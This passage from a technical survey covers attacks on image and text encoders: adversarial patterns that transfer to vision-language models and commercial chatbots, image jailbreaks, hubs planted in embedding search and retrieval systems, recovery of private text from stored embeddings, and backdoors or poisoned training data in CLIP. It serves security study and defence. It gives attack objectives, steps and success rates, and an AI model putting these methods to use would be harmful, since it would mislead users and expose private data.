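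Retraining an encoder to resist attack can reduce the damage. The patterns removed only 13% and 7% of the accuracy of two adversarially trained CLIP encoders. Visible patches, which can change each pixel by any amount, removed about 96% from both. Patch size may partly explain that result. Huang and colleagues penalised size only a third as heavily with 64 surrogates as with 16, and the damage to ordinary encoders rose from 50% to 96%.

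### From the encoder to the chatbot

Huang and colleagues also added the patterns to images given to four vision-language models. They had not used these models or their encoders to prepare the attack. The table gives the share of each model's score that the 64-encoder pattern removed. The captioning score measures how closely a model's captions match those written by people.

| Model | Image encoder | Captions, MSCOCO (%) | Captions, Flickr30k (%) | Questions, OK-VQA (%) | Questions, VizWiz (%) |
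|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |

All four models inherited some of the shared encoder's weakness, but they were not equally vulnerable. OpenFlamingo lost much more of its captioning score than LLaVA, so the way a model uses the encoder's output must matter. The gap between MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 is harder to interpret, because they take images of different sizes and the researchers had to rescale the pattern for each. A builder who knows that an encoder is vulnerable still has to test the whole product to find out how much damage an attack can do.

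A second set of patterns steered models towards one of ten sentences. Averaged over the eight classification datasets, the 64-encoder version made the nine test encoders choose the attacker's sentence 80% of the time. The effect on captions depended on the target sentence. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a shark flying over a city. When the target was a threat to destroy the user's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags but no threat.

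### Why some attacks do not transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues provide the main evidence against broad inheritance. They looked for image jailbreaks, images that make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. With full access to a model, they always succeeded, whether or not its language part had undergone safety training. Broadly, that training did not cover such inputs. They add that building a vision-language model can unintentionally remove some of the safety training.

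They then tested whether the images worked on other models, using more than 40 open models in all. The images had almost no effect on any model they had not been optimised against, even one with the same image encoder. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

Attack images transferred with partial success only between nearly identical models. In one experiment, four models started with the same encoder, language model and projector, and three of them received additional training data. An image prepared on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model. Images did not transfer at all to a model whose developers had trained the projector in a separate first stage. Images prepared on eight models closely related to the target at once transferred strongly,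 except when the target had that extra stage.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the projectors are responsible. Two models can give similar answers while representing an image by very different vectors, so a change to one model's vectors may mean nothing to the other. They prove this for a simple case. Suppose that a network takes the dot product of an internal vector of *H* numbers with weights *w*, and that a second network computes the same function from a randomly rotated version of that vector. An attacker who adds δ to the first network's vector changes its output by *w*·δ. Adding the same δ to the second network's vector changes the output by *w*·(*Q*δ), where *Q* is a rotation. For the most effective δ of a given length, the average size of the second effect, as a share of the first, is approximately

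$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

which is 1.2% when *H* is 4,096. The effect is also as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Their measurements support this explanation. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar image vectors after the projector. When they bypassed the projector and optimised those vectors directly, the attack did transfer.

The proof doesn't rule out inheritance, though, because it assumes the attacker adds the same change to each model's internal vectors. An altered photograph enters the model before the projector, so each model's projector transforms the alteration along with the rest of the picture. Gupta and colleagues' own theory predicts that attacks on the input will transfer between models that compute the same function.

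The attacks also have different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised each image through a complete model to produce particular answers, so the image could exploit quirks of that model's projector. Huang and colleagues made the encoder misrepresent what was in the picture. Every projector learns to pass on ordinary image content, so many projectors may also pass on a false "shark", whereas a pattern that exploits one model's quirks does not work on others. This could explain the differing results, but neither paper tests it.

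Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable attacks may exist, and *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) later reported partial transfer to commercial models. The success rate was 60% with CLIP as the surrogate and 50% with SigLIP, so a shared CLIP encoder cannot fully explain the transfer.

Natively multimodal models, which learn from images and text together from the start, might avoid this shared weakness. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rando and colleagues in which image jailbreaks failed to transfer between versions of Chameleon, Meta's model of this type. They did not test such models, but suggest that these, too, represent images differently from one another. As with the other failed jailbreaks, this result leaves open whether simpler attacks that change what a model recognizes in an image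 would transfer.

### Commercial models

The most extensive recent test suggests that attacks built on public encoders can also fool commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs using only three public CLIP encoders, then gave them to ten commercial models they had not queried in advance. Each photograph had its own perturbation and target picture. On average, 77.1% of the attacks succeeded with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Results for six of the models show that smaller changes also worked.

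| Model | Success at 8/255 (%) | Success at 12/255 (%) | Success at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 64 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 40 | 63 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53 | 67 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 72 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59 | 71 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 67 | 79.7 |

An attack counted as successful if a language model gave the descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture a similarity score above 0.5 out of 1. A stricter threshold would lower the success rate. The attack also disrupted tasks with clearer answers. On questions about images, the six models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. When asked whether pictures were unsafe, GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

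Extra reasoning did not reliably help. The share of images that fooled GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. This fits the third premise, since a language model can't recover image details that its visual features no longer contain.

Qwen 3.5 was among the most vulnerable models, although its developers describe it as natively multimodal. A model described that way may or may not contain a separate image encoder. The results also don't show that the commercial models contain CLIP. Their encoders may be derived from it, or they may have learned similar features from similar data. In the second case, switching to an independently trained encoder would give a builder less protection than in the first.

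An older attack that used the same three CLIP encoders succeeded only 36.2% of the time on the ten models. The improvement came entirely from the attack method, so a product that passes a transfer test today may fail a later test that uses a stronger attack.

These attacks work in ordinary browser interfaces as well as through APIs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing altered images in the browser. In one example, all three described a picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate.

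### Navigation and robots

An inherited weakness can affect where a robot goes. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on LM-Nav, which guides an outdoor robot by written instructions. A language model extracts landmarks from the instructions, such as "a stop sign" or "a white truck". An unmodified CLIP ViT-L/14 then scores how well each landmark matches photographs stored in a map, and LM-Nav chooses a route that balances high scores against distance. A third model drives the robot along the route.

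The researchers assumed that the attacker could alter photographs in the map. They changed some to match landmarks along a false route and others, which competed with these, to match the landmarks less well. The changes were hard to see. For photographs matched to text, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 40.45 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of about 2.4 brightness levels out of 255. The researchers tested ten routes in each of two maps built from a real robot's recordings.

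| Measure (%) | Large map, 278 locations | Small map, 241 locations |
|---|---|---|
| Routes diverted to a different endpoint | 100 | 100 |
| Altered locations accepted as the intended landmarks | 91.7 | 79.9 |
| Overlap with the attacker's planned route | 98.7 | 89.2 |
| Routes ending at the attacker's chosen location | 90 | 30 |

Diverting the robot was easier than sending it to a chosen place. LM-Nav adds up the scores for all the landmarks, so an earlier location with high scores can outrank the attacker's endpoint. Islam and colleagues ran the experiments on a workstation, without a moving robot. The results therefore show that the route planner fails, but not whether a robot's other sensors or safety systems would stop the robot. The attacker also needs write access to the map, which many outsiders would not have.

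They also tested a noise-based detector like the one Salman and colleagues proposed, except that it measures how far noise moves the embedding instead of whether noise changes the label. It was 96.3% accurate with very weak noise. If its errors were evenly divided between false alarms and misses, it would still flag about ten locations in an unaltered map of 278. The attacker in this test did not try to evade the detector.

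More recent work on robots has moved from stored photographs to printed patches that an attacker can place in the scene. *When Robots Obey the Patch* studies universal patches against vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies patch attacks on robots that also predict how a scene will change. The attacker places the same patch on whichever object they want the robot to mishandle.

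Attacks on robots don't always exploit a weakness inherited from the encoder. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker optimises a patch using either the target robot model's gradients or its output actions. The patch may exploit any part of that model, so its success would not show that other robots with the same encoder are vulnerable.

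## Attacks on search indexes built from embeddings

A search index built from embeddings faces two separate threats. An attacker who can add items, as any seller on an online marketplace can, may plant one that appears in results where it doesn't belong. Someone who obtains a copy of the stored vectors may recover the private text or pictures they were made from. A defence against one of these attacks usually does little against the other. An attacker can also steer search results through a backdoored text encoder, without touching the index.

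### Natural hubs

A hub is an item whose embedding lies close to those of many unrelated queries. Hubs appear in ordinary collections without an attacker. To see why, let $q_1,\dots,q_n$ be the embeddings of *n* queries, each of length 1, and let *c* be their average. For an item whose embedding *v* also has length 1, the average cosine similarity with all the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot q_i = v\cdot c$$

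An item nearer to *c* therefore has an advantage, on average. This matters when the competing items are almost equally close to the query, as they are in high dimensions. If 5,000 items point in random directions in three dimensions, the nearest one to a query is typically within about 2°, and a slight advantage is too small to rank another item above it. In 1,024 dimensions, the nearest of 5,000 random items is still about 83° away, and nearly all the rest are close to 90°. Small advantages then determine which item ranks first, so the same few central items rank first repeatedly.

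Real embeddings don't point in random directions, but those of matching items in different modalities are still far enough apart for hubs to form. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) found that ImageBind's embeddings of images and their captions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.311, an angle of about 72°. When they searched 5,000 MS COCO photographs with 25,000 captions, five per photograph, the most common natural hub was the top result for 102 captions, at least 97 of which described other photographs.

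### Making a hub on purpose

To produce a hub, an attacker uses the single-target attack described earlier for adversarial illusions but replaces the target's embedding with the average embedding *c* of a sample of likely queries. The altered image can be anything, such as an advertisement, and the attacker doesn't need to know what else the collection contains.

In this small example, each embedding has four numbers. The text queries "car", "food" and "house" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Photographs occupy a different region of the space, so they all have a large fourth number. The last three columns give cosine similarities.

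| Item | Embedding | "car" | "food" | "house" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a car | (5, 0, 0, 12) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph of food | (0, 5, 0, 12) | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Photograph of a house | (0, 0, 5, 12) | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Advertisement, unaltered | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertisement, altered | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average query points along (1, 1, 1, 0). The altered advertisement's embedding has moved only part of the way toward that direction, but it already ranks above every genuine photograph for every query.

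ImageBind has the same weakness. The average text query had a mean cosine similarity of 0.454 with the individual queries, and the altered images reached 0.392, compared with 0.311 for a genuine image and its caption. The 0.454 is roughly predictable because the mean cosine between the queries and the direction of *c* equals the length of *c*, and the square of that length is the mean cosine between pairs of queries. Two random texts in ImageBind have a mean cosine of 0.219, whose square root is 0.47. As a rough warning for builders, a hub is possible if the square root of the mean similarity between queries exceeds the typical similarity between a query and its correct result.

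### How far one hub reaches

Zhang and colleagues built each hub from 100 random captions, 0.4% of the 25,000, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. With ImageBind, a hub ranked first for an average of 21,136 captions, about 207 times as many as the most common natural hub. The matching photograph ranked first for only 10.9% of captions, down from 48.4%. It still ranked in the top ten for 79.8%, down from 81.0%, because a single hub pushes other results down by only one place, and an attacker would need several hubs to fill the page.

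The attack also worked at 8/255, where the hub ranked first for 62.8% of captions. Its success depended more on how well the attacker guessed what users would ask. Hubs built from captions of video clips ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, compared with 10.6% for hubs built from descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for hubs built from a bird dataset.

Image queries were much harder to exploit than text queries. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the ImageBind hub came first for only 5.5% of image queries, although it reached the top ten for 87.7%. Images lie close together, so the hub beats the unrelated pictures but not the genuine match. In the toy example, suppose the user searches with another photograph of a car, (8, 0, 0, 15), and the attacker aims at the average of the three stored photographs, (5, 5, 5, 36). The query's cosine similarity is 0.995 with the stored car,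 0.92 with the hub and 0.81 with the food.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an image search application from a tutorial by Pinecone, which sells a vector database. The application used a proprietary version of CLIP, so they prepared the hubs using the public OpenCLIP. The hubs came first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%, compared with the 0.5% and 2.5% expected of a random picture among 200. This shows that the attack can work against an encoder the attacker has never seen, but the test was small, with only 200 bird pictures, and a commercial catalogue would contain many more close matches.

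How well the attack transferred again depended on how similar the encoders were. In text-to-image search, hubs prepared on three other encoders ranked first for 76.9% of captions in ImageBind and 76.2% in OpenCLIP's vision transformer, which are closely related. The rates for AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 were 0.2% and 0.1%. An attack that queried the target encoder 100,000 times instead of using a surrogate did better on those two, but its hubs still ranked first for no more than 5% of captions.

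### Hubs for one topic

A spammer may prefer an item that appears only in searches about a chosen subject, since users and moderators will quickly notice a picture that appears for every query. To make such an item, the spammer averages only the queries about that subject. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of defining a subject with ImageBind.

The target for a hub aimed at a word was the average embedding of the captions containing that word. These hubs ranked first for 28.6% of captions with the word and 0.2% of other captions. For hubs aimed at a theme, the captions were sorted into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings, and the target was the average of one group. These hubs ranked first for every caption in the group and 8.6% of the rest. Captions that share a word can be about different things, so their average is a poorer target than the average of a group with similar embeddings.

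### What hubness corrections can do

Search engineers have long corrected for natural hubs. One method, Querybank Normalisation (QB-Norm), keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which items come first for any of them. When a user's query returns one of those items first, the system rescales the scores. If $s_j$ is item *j*'s similarity with the user's query and $p_{jk}$ its similarity with the *k*-th of its closest queries in the bank, the new score is

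$$\frac{\exp(\beta s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta p_{jk})}$$

where β sets the strength of the correction. An item that resembles everything gets a large denominator. In the toy example, with β = 10 and the three text queries as the bank, the altered advertisement's score for "car" drops to 0.33 while the car photograph gets 0.96.

This defense worked very well against general-purpose hubs. In the ImageBind test, the rate at which they ranked first fell from 85.1% to zero, and ordinary search without a hub improved slightly, from 48.4% to 49.9%. Hubs aimed at a theme still ranked first for 95.3% of their target captions, and hubs aimed at a word did so for 22.9%. A bank of typical queries contains few queries about any one topic, so a hub for that topic looks like a genuinely relevant item.

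The correction also takes a lot of computation, because the system must compare new items with the whole bank. If it does so only periodically, a new hub works until the next update. With a variant over 100 times faster, general-purpose hubs returned to the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% with the full method. None of these hubs had been designed to evade the correction.

Altering each image before embedding it, such as by compressing or blurring it, was a poor substitute. Ordinary searches returned the right image first 14.1% less often on average, and hubs prepared with the alterations in mind still came first for 24.6% of captions.

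### When a model answers from the results

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection and gives the results to a language model, which bases its answer on them. An attack that plants an image in the collection works only if the search returns the image and the model changes its answer because of it. Three recent attacks meet these conditions in different ways.

*One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea et al., 2025) attacked systems that store document pages as screenshots. It altered one page by up to 8/255 per pixel value, using a loss that combined the page's similarity to the query with the probability of the attacker's answer. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) changed a visible detail in a photograph, such as the number of toes on a rooster, and left the rest unchanged. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen et al., 2026) altered the pixels of images unrelated to the question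 so that these images would crowd out the useful results, without aiming for a particular wrong answer.

| | Shereen and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Weights of the encoder and the answering model | None | Weights of the image encoder and the captioning model |
| Images planted per question | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Size of collection | 1,000 pages | 30,000 photographs | 481,782 image-text records |
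| Retrieval | First in 40–100% of runs | First for 57–88% of questions | In the top three every time with SigLIP, searching by image alone |
| Effect on answers | Similarity of 0.55–1.00 to the attacker's answer, with the image supplied directly | Attacker's answer to 40–65% of questions | 78% of the answers that search had corrected became wrong |

The attacks can't be ranked by the bottom row because it mixes three different measures. Shereen and colleagues gave the altered page to the answering model whether or not the search had found it, and each of their retrieval rates for a single question comes from only five runs. Liang and colleagues counted only the images they managed to build, 73% of those attempted. Including the failures would lower their range to roughly 29–48%. Ju and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong without search and right with it.

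#### One altered page

With CLIP as the encoder, the page altered to target a single question always ranked first for that question. ColPali and GME, two newer encoders designed or trained for document search, ranked the altered page first in 40–80% of runs.

The difference was larger when Shereen and colleagues tried to use one page to make the system refuse every question. CLIP ranked that page first for 90–98% of test questions, whereas ColPali and GME never ranked it first and placed it in the top five for at most 19%. Plots of the embeddings showed a clear gap between text and images in CLIP but hardly any in the other two. This fits the geometry of hubs, since genuine matches are closer to the question when no gap separates text from images.

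The pixel attack failed completely without access to the models, as pages prepared on other encoders were never returned. The researchers had more success when they asked two commercial models to draw a misleading page. Gemini's pages ranked first in 60–100% of runs but hardly affected the answers, whose similarity to the attacker's answer was 0.40–0.55. Pages from attacks that had failed to transfer scored about 0.46, so most of that similarity comes from being on the same topic. GPT-5's pages ranked first in only 20–40% of runs but raised the similarity to 0.63–0.88. These pages relied on visible text, which a reviewer could read.

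Returning five pages instead of one stopped attacks that weren't designed for it, but with CLIP, attackers who planned for it still succeeded. Using another model to judge whether the page and the answer were relevant had a similar weakness. Two of the three judges caught almost every attack at first, but almost none once the attacker had optimised against them. However, images that fooled one judge didn't fool the others, so a judge unknown to the attacker may still be useful.

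#### A false fact in a natural photograph

Liang and colleagues carried out their attack without using gradients. One model planned an edit that would make a chosen wrong answer look right, an image editor made the edit, and a third step checked the result. The edited photograph kept its general subject, so search engines still rated it as relevant, whether they compared the question with the image's embedding or with an automatically written caption.

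The six answering models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When shown the edited photograph, they gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. They also did so for 62.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without any image. Colour changes were the most effective, at 86.9%, and layout changes the least, at 53.9%.

Existing filters missed most of the attack's images. A forgery detector blocked 3.9% of them. Checks on their captions blocked 22.8%, because a caption such as "a rooster in a yard" contains nothing false. Showing the models three retrieved images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

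The retrieval rates may overstate the attack's success, because the researchers planted each image in a general collection of photographs rather than one assembled to answer the questions. In an encyclopaedia with its own picture of the same bird, the fake would have to outrank that picture too.

#### Crowding out the evidence

The system that Ju and colleagues attacked generates a caption for each new image and searches by image and caption together. Their loss function therefore includes a term that makes the captioning model more likely to give the altered image the same caption as the original. In tests where a single model served as both encoder and captioner, adding this term raised the share of preserved captions from 1.8% to 73.2% with BLIP and from 0.4% to 79.4% with CoCa. The resulting records look harmless because each caption correctly describes its picture.

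Averaged over three encoders and four answering models, accuracy was 17.4% without search, 30.4% with search and about 17.2% after the attack, so the planted images cancelled the benefit of searching. The effect depended heavily on the number of planted images. In image-only searches with SigLIP, one planted image was always in the top three results but spoiled only 22.8% of the eligible answers, while three planted images, enough to fill all three places, spoiled 95.2%.

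This attack also applies to questions whose answers editing a photograph can't falsify. Of the 1,000 questions in the main test, 801 asked about facts that a picture doesn't show, such as the year a building was constructed. But the attack depends on the encoder: when Ju and colleagues moved the images to a system with a different one, the images ranked in the top three for only 3% of questions. The method also penalises visible changes but sets no perturbation bound, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with those of attacks limited to 8/255 or 16/255.

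A builder can thus hinder both pixel attacks by keeping the encoder secret or changing it, but this does not hinder the edited photographs. Those work because the model relies on what the picture shows, so defending against them requires checking the picture against other evidence.

### Recovering text from its embedding

Companies sometimes send only embeddings to an outside database, assuming that nobody can read them. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that this assumption is unsafe for short texts. Their method, Vec2Text, is a form of embedding inversion, which means reconstructing an input from its embedding. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can submit texts to the encoder that produced it, but has no access to the encoder's weights.

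1. Embed a large number of public texts and train a language model to guess each text from its embedding.
2. Use this model to make a first guess for the stolen embedding.
3. Embed the guess and compare the result with the stolen embedding.
4. Give a second model the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them. It proposes a better guess.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, keeping the guesses whose embeddings come closest.

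In one example, the first guess had a German painter's name right but the date and place of birth wrong. The fourth round of correction reproduced the sentence exactly.

Exact recovery depends on the repeated comparison. For 32-token Wikipedia passages, the first model alone recovered none exactly, 50 rounds of correction recovered 40.6%, and tracking several candidate texts in each round raised this to 92.0%. Text length is the main obstacle. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial encoders, with at most five rounds and one candidate per round.

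| Encoder | Texts | Study | Recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | Morris and colleagues | 92.0 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | Morris and colleagues | 60.9 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | Morris and colleagues | 8.0 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | Elaasar and Lopes | 47.4 |
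| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General prompts, 60–80 characters | Elaasar and Lopes | 24.5 |
| Mistral mistral-embed | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | Elaasar and Lopes | 31.6 |
| GTR-base | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | Elaasar and Lopes | 14.8 |

The lower rates in the newer study don't show that encoders have become safer. Both studies tested GTR-base, and its rate was far lower under the attack that needed fewer resources, though the texts and training data also differed. The health-related prompts were often formulaic ("What are the symptoms of..."), which may have made them easier to guess.

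Text reconstructed inexactly from an embedding can still reveal personal information. Morris and colleagues inverted the embeddings of 32-token extracts from hospital notes, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. They recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly, but 89% of the full names.

### Translating between embedding spaces

Vec2Text requires the attacker to know which encoder produced the vectors and to have access to it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into the space of one that the attacker can use. It needs no text whose embedding is known in both spaces.

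The translator consists of an adapter $A_1$ for the unknown space, a shared network *T* and an output adapter $B_2$ for the known space, so a stolen vector *u* becomes $B_2(T(A_1(u)))$. A matching set of adapters translates in the other direction. Training imposes three main conditions: a second network trained to spot translated vectors must be unable to tell them from genuine ones, a vector translated to the other space and back must return to its starting point, and vectors that were close together before translation must remain close afterwards. The method relies on the hypothesis that encoders trained for similar purposes arrange meanings in similar patterns, even though the individual numbers in their vectors have nothing in common.

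When the attack translated vectors between five text encoders, the correct match was the closest of 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases. On one pair of encoders, the attack needed about 50,000 stolen embeddings to work well and failed with 10,000.

Jha and colleagues then tried to extract information from the translated vectors. For some pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructed emails revealed something about the originals. This measure is generous and covers only 50 emails. One reconstruction indicated only that an expense report was coming. For hospital records, when the encoders came from different families, ten guesses included a correct medical condition for 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% for someone who had the original encoder. Translation therefore loses a lot of detail, but a leaked database can still reveal information even if the encoder is secret.

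### Images and multimodal embeddings

Exact recovery from an embedding is much less plausible for photographs than for short texts. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 carries at most 480 bits, while its GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 32 bits per number. The embedding therefore has more than 50 times as many bits as the text, but a photograph has far more bits than its embedding, as calculated earlier.

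People's privacy seldom depends on exact pixels. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed faces from the embeddings of a face recognition system, and other work that found a great deal of visual detail in the output of image classifiers. The image generator BindDiffusion turns ImageBind embeddings into new pictures, many of which show the original subject. Ramos and colleagues found that embeddings also keep traces of camera type and compression. A leaked index of photographs could therefore reveal what the pictures show and something about how people took them, even if nobody can restore the originals.

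Jha and colleagues included CLIP in their translation tests, but only with text as input. When they translated CLIP embeddings into the embedding spaces of other encoders, the correct vector ranked first in 72% of cases for IBM's Granite and 61% for Stella, but in 1% or less for two others. The results apply to captions and search queries embedded with CLIP, and don't measure what an attacker could learn from its image embeddings.

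### What noise costs

The simplest defence adds random noise to every stored vector. Morris and colleagues tested it on GTR-base with ten rounds of correction. They added a random value with standard deviation λ to each of the embedding's 768 numbers. The embedding has length 1, and the noise has a typical length of λ√768, which is 0.28 for λ = 0.01 and 2.8 for λ = 0.1. The smaller amount turns the vector by about 15° and the larger by about 70°.

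At λ = 0.01, the average score on a standard measure of search quality fell by only 2%, from 0.302 to 0.296, while the overlap between reconstructed and original text fell to 13% of its previous level. At λ = 0.1, the average search score was 0.003, which means search had almost entirely stopped working. A useful setting therefore exists, but builders have to find it for each encoder.

The test makes the defence look stronger than it is, because Morris and colleagues had trained their inversion models on embeddings without noise, and an attacker who expects noise could train on noisy ones. They also point out that a failed reconstruction may still reveal the general subject, such as a patient's area of treatment, and search cannot work unless the embeddings keep some of that information. They recommend protecting embeddings as strictly as the raw text. For a builder, that means applying the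 same access controls and deletion rules to the index as to the documents.

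## Backdoors in released checkpoints

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in an encoder during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph. The encoder works normally on other inputs, so its benchmark scores don't reveal the backdoor. An adversarial illusion works on an encoder that nobody has tampered with, but the attacker has to compute a new alteration for each input, whereas anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can add it to any image. A learned shortcut, such as CLIP's use of a logo to recognise garbage trucks, can look just like a backdoor, but it comes from ordinary training data and nobody intended it.

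Suppose an encoder treats any image with a yellow sticker as harmless. This could be an accident, if the training data included many photographs of inspected goods with yellow stickers and captions containing the word "safe". Or someone could have deliberately put stickers on a few hundred violent pictures and written similar captions for them. The weights can't show which happened, because training depends on the image-caption pairs, whatever the motive for supplying them. Finding out requires outside evidence, such as the training data or a record of who changed the checkpoint.

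The builder of a content filter has to fix the fault whether someone planted it or the encoder learned it by accident, since people who discover an accidental shortcut can exploit it as easily as a backdoor. Better training data may be enough to fix an accidental shortcut. If someone planted the behaviour, they may have planted other triggers too, so the builder should stop trusting that source.

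### Altering a trained encoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers an attacker who alters a clean encoder and publishes it for others to download. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, a collection of unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the target, such as a truck. They don't need access to the downstream builder's data or training.

Let *f* be the clean encoder, *f*′ the altered copy, *r* the reference image, *x* an ordinary image and *x* ⊕ *e* the same image with the trigger. With one reference image, the attacker adjusts *f*′ to minimise

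$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r))\big]\;-\;\lambda_1\cos(f'(r),f(r))\;-\;\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(f'(x),f(x))\big]$$

The first term pulls the embedding of every triggered image towards the truck's. The λ₁ term keeps the truck's embedding where it was, so a classifier still recognises it as a truck. The λ₂ term does the same for ordinary images, which preserves accuracy and hides the attack. All three terms are necessary. In one test, leaving out the λ₂ term reduced the attack's success from 99.7% to 9.1%, because the classifier could no longer recognise the truck from the damaged encoder's embeddings.

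Jia and colleagues inserted a backdoor into OpenAI's CLIP, using a white square covering about 5% of the picture as the trigger. Classifiers trained on the altered model's image embeddings assigned 99.3% to nearly 100% of triggered images to the attacker's class, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. Zero-shot classification was just as vulnerable, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.8 points. The zero-shot result for pictures of house numbers means little, however, because clean CLIP was right only 12% of the time and already assigned 54% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

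The attack depends on the downstream classifier recognising the reference image. Three truck photographs, used separately, gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker who is unsure which photograph will work can use several.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without directly modifying the model. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, assumed only that the attacker can get some image-caption pairs into the data a provider collects from the web. The poisoned images show many different subjects but all carry the same small patch, and their captions all describe the attacker's target. Because the patch is the only thing the images have in common, the encoder learns during training to associate it with the target.

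Contrastive training could also match the poisoned pairs by moving the captions' embeddings towards the images, which would leave the image encoder without a backdoor. The attack uses varied captions to make this less likely, because changing how the image encoder responds to one patch is easier than changing how the text encoder encodes many different sentences.

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on 3 million image-caption pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, about half of the backdoor attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded. Two images with the backdoor patch had a typical cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for ordinary images. Attacks to make the model misclassify one particular image succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs.

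In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) used the same 3 million pairs and reached 95% success by poisoning only 75 of them. They trained for 64 passes over the data instead of 30 and used a single target, "banana", which may explain the difference. At OpenAI's scale of 400 million pairs, the two poisoning rates would correspond to 10,000 and 40,000 images, but neither study trained a model from scratch on that much data.

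An attacker could reach such numbers. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) reports that earlier researchers gained control of part of a web-scale dataset at low cost. An attacker can also start from a finished checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues trained OpenAI's CLIP further on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoor worked 94.6% of the time, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%.

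Checking captions doesn't reliably expose poisoned training data. In one experiment, a trigger patch appeared only on images whose original captions already mentioned bananas. The backdoor still succeeded 83.6% of the time, and an automatic detection method found 3 of the 1,500 poisoned examples.

### Attacks on vision-language models

Later attacks made the trigger harder to remove or moved part of the backdoor elsewhere. Two from 2024 are named BadCLIP, so Xiang and colleagues distinguish them by first author. Liang-BadCLIP optimises a patch so that images containing it match the target's text. Bai-BadCLIP works through prompt learning, in which a builder trains the prompts instead of writing them.

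Xiang and colleagues combined clean and backdoored parts to locate each backdoor. Liang-BadCLIP succeeded 99.9% of the time with the backdoored image encoder and a clean text encoder, but only 9.9% with a clean image encoder and the backdoored text encoder, which is about chance for ten classes. Bai-BadCLIP succeeded every time when both the learned prompt and the trigger were present, and about 10% of the time with only one of them. Xiang and colleagues also built BadTextTower, a backdoor in the text encoder.

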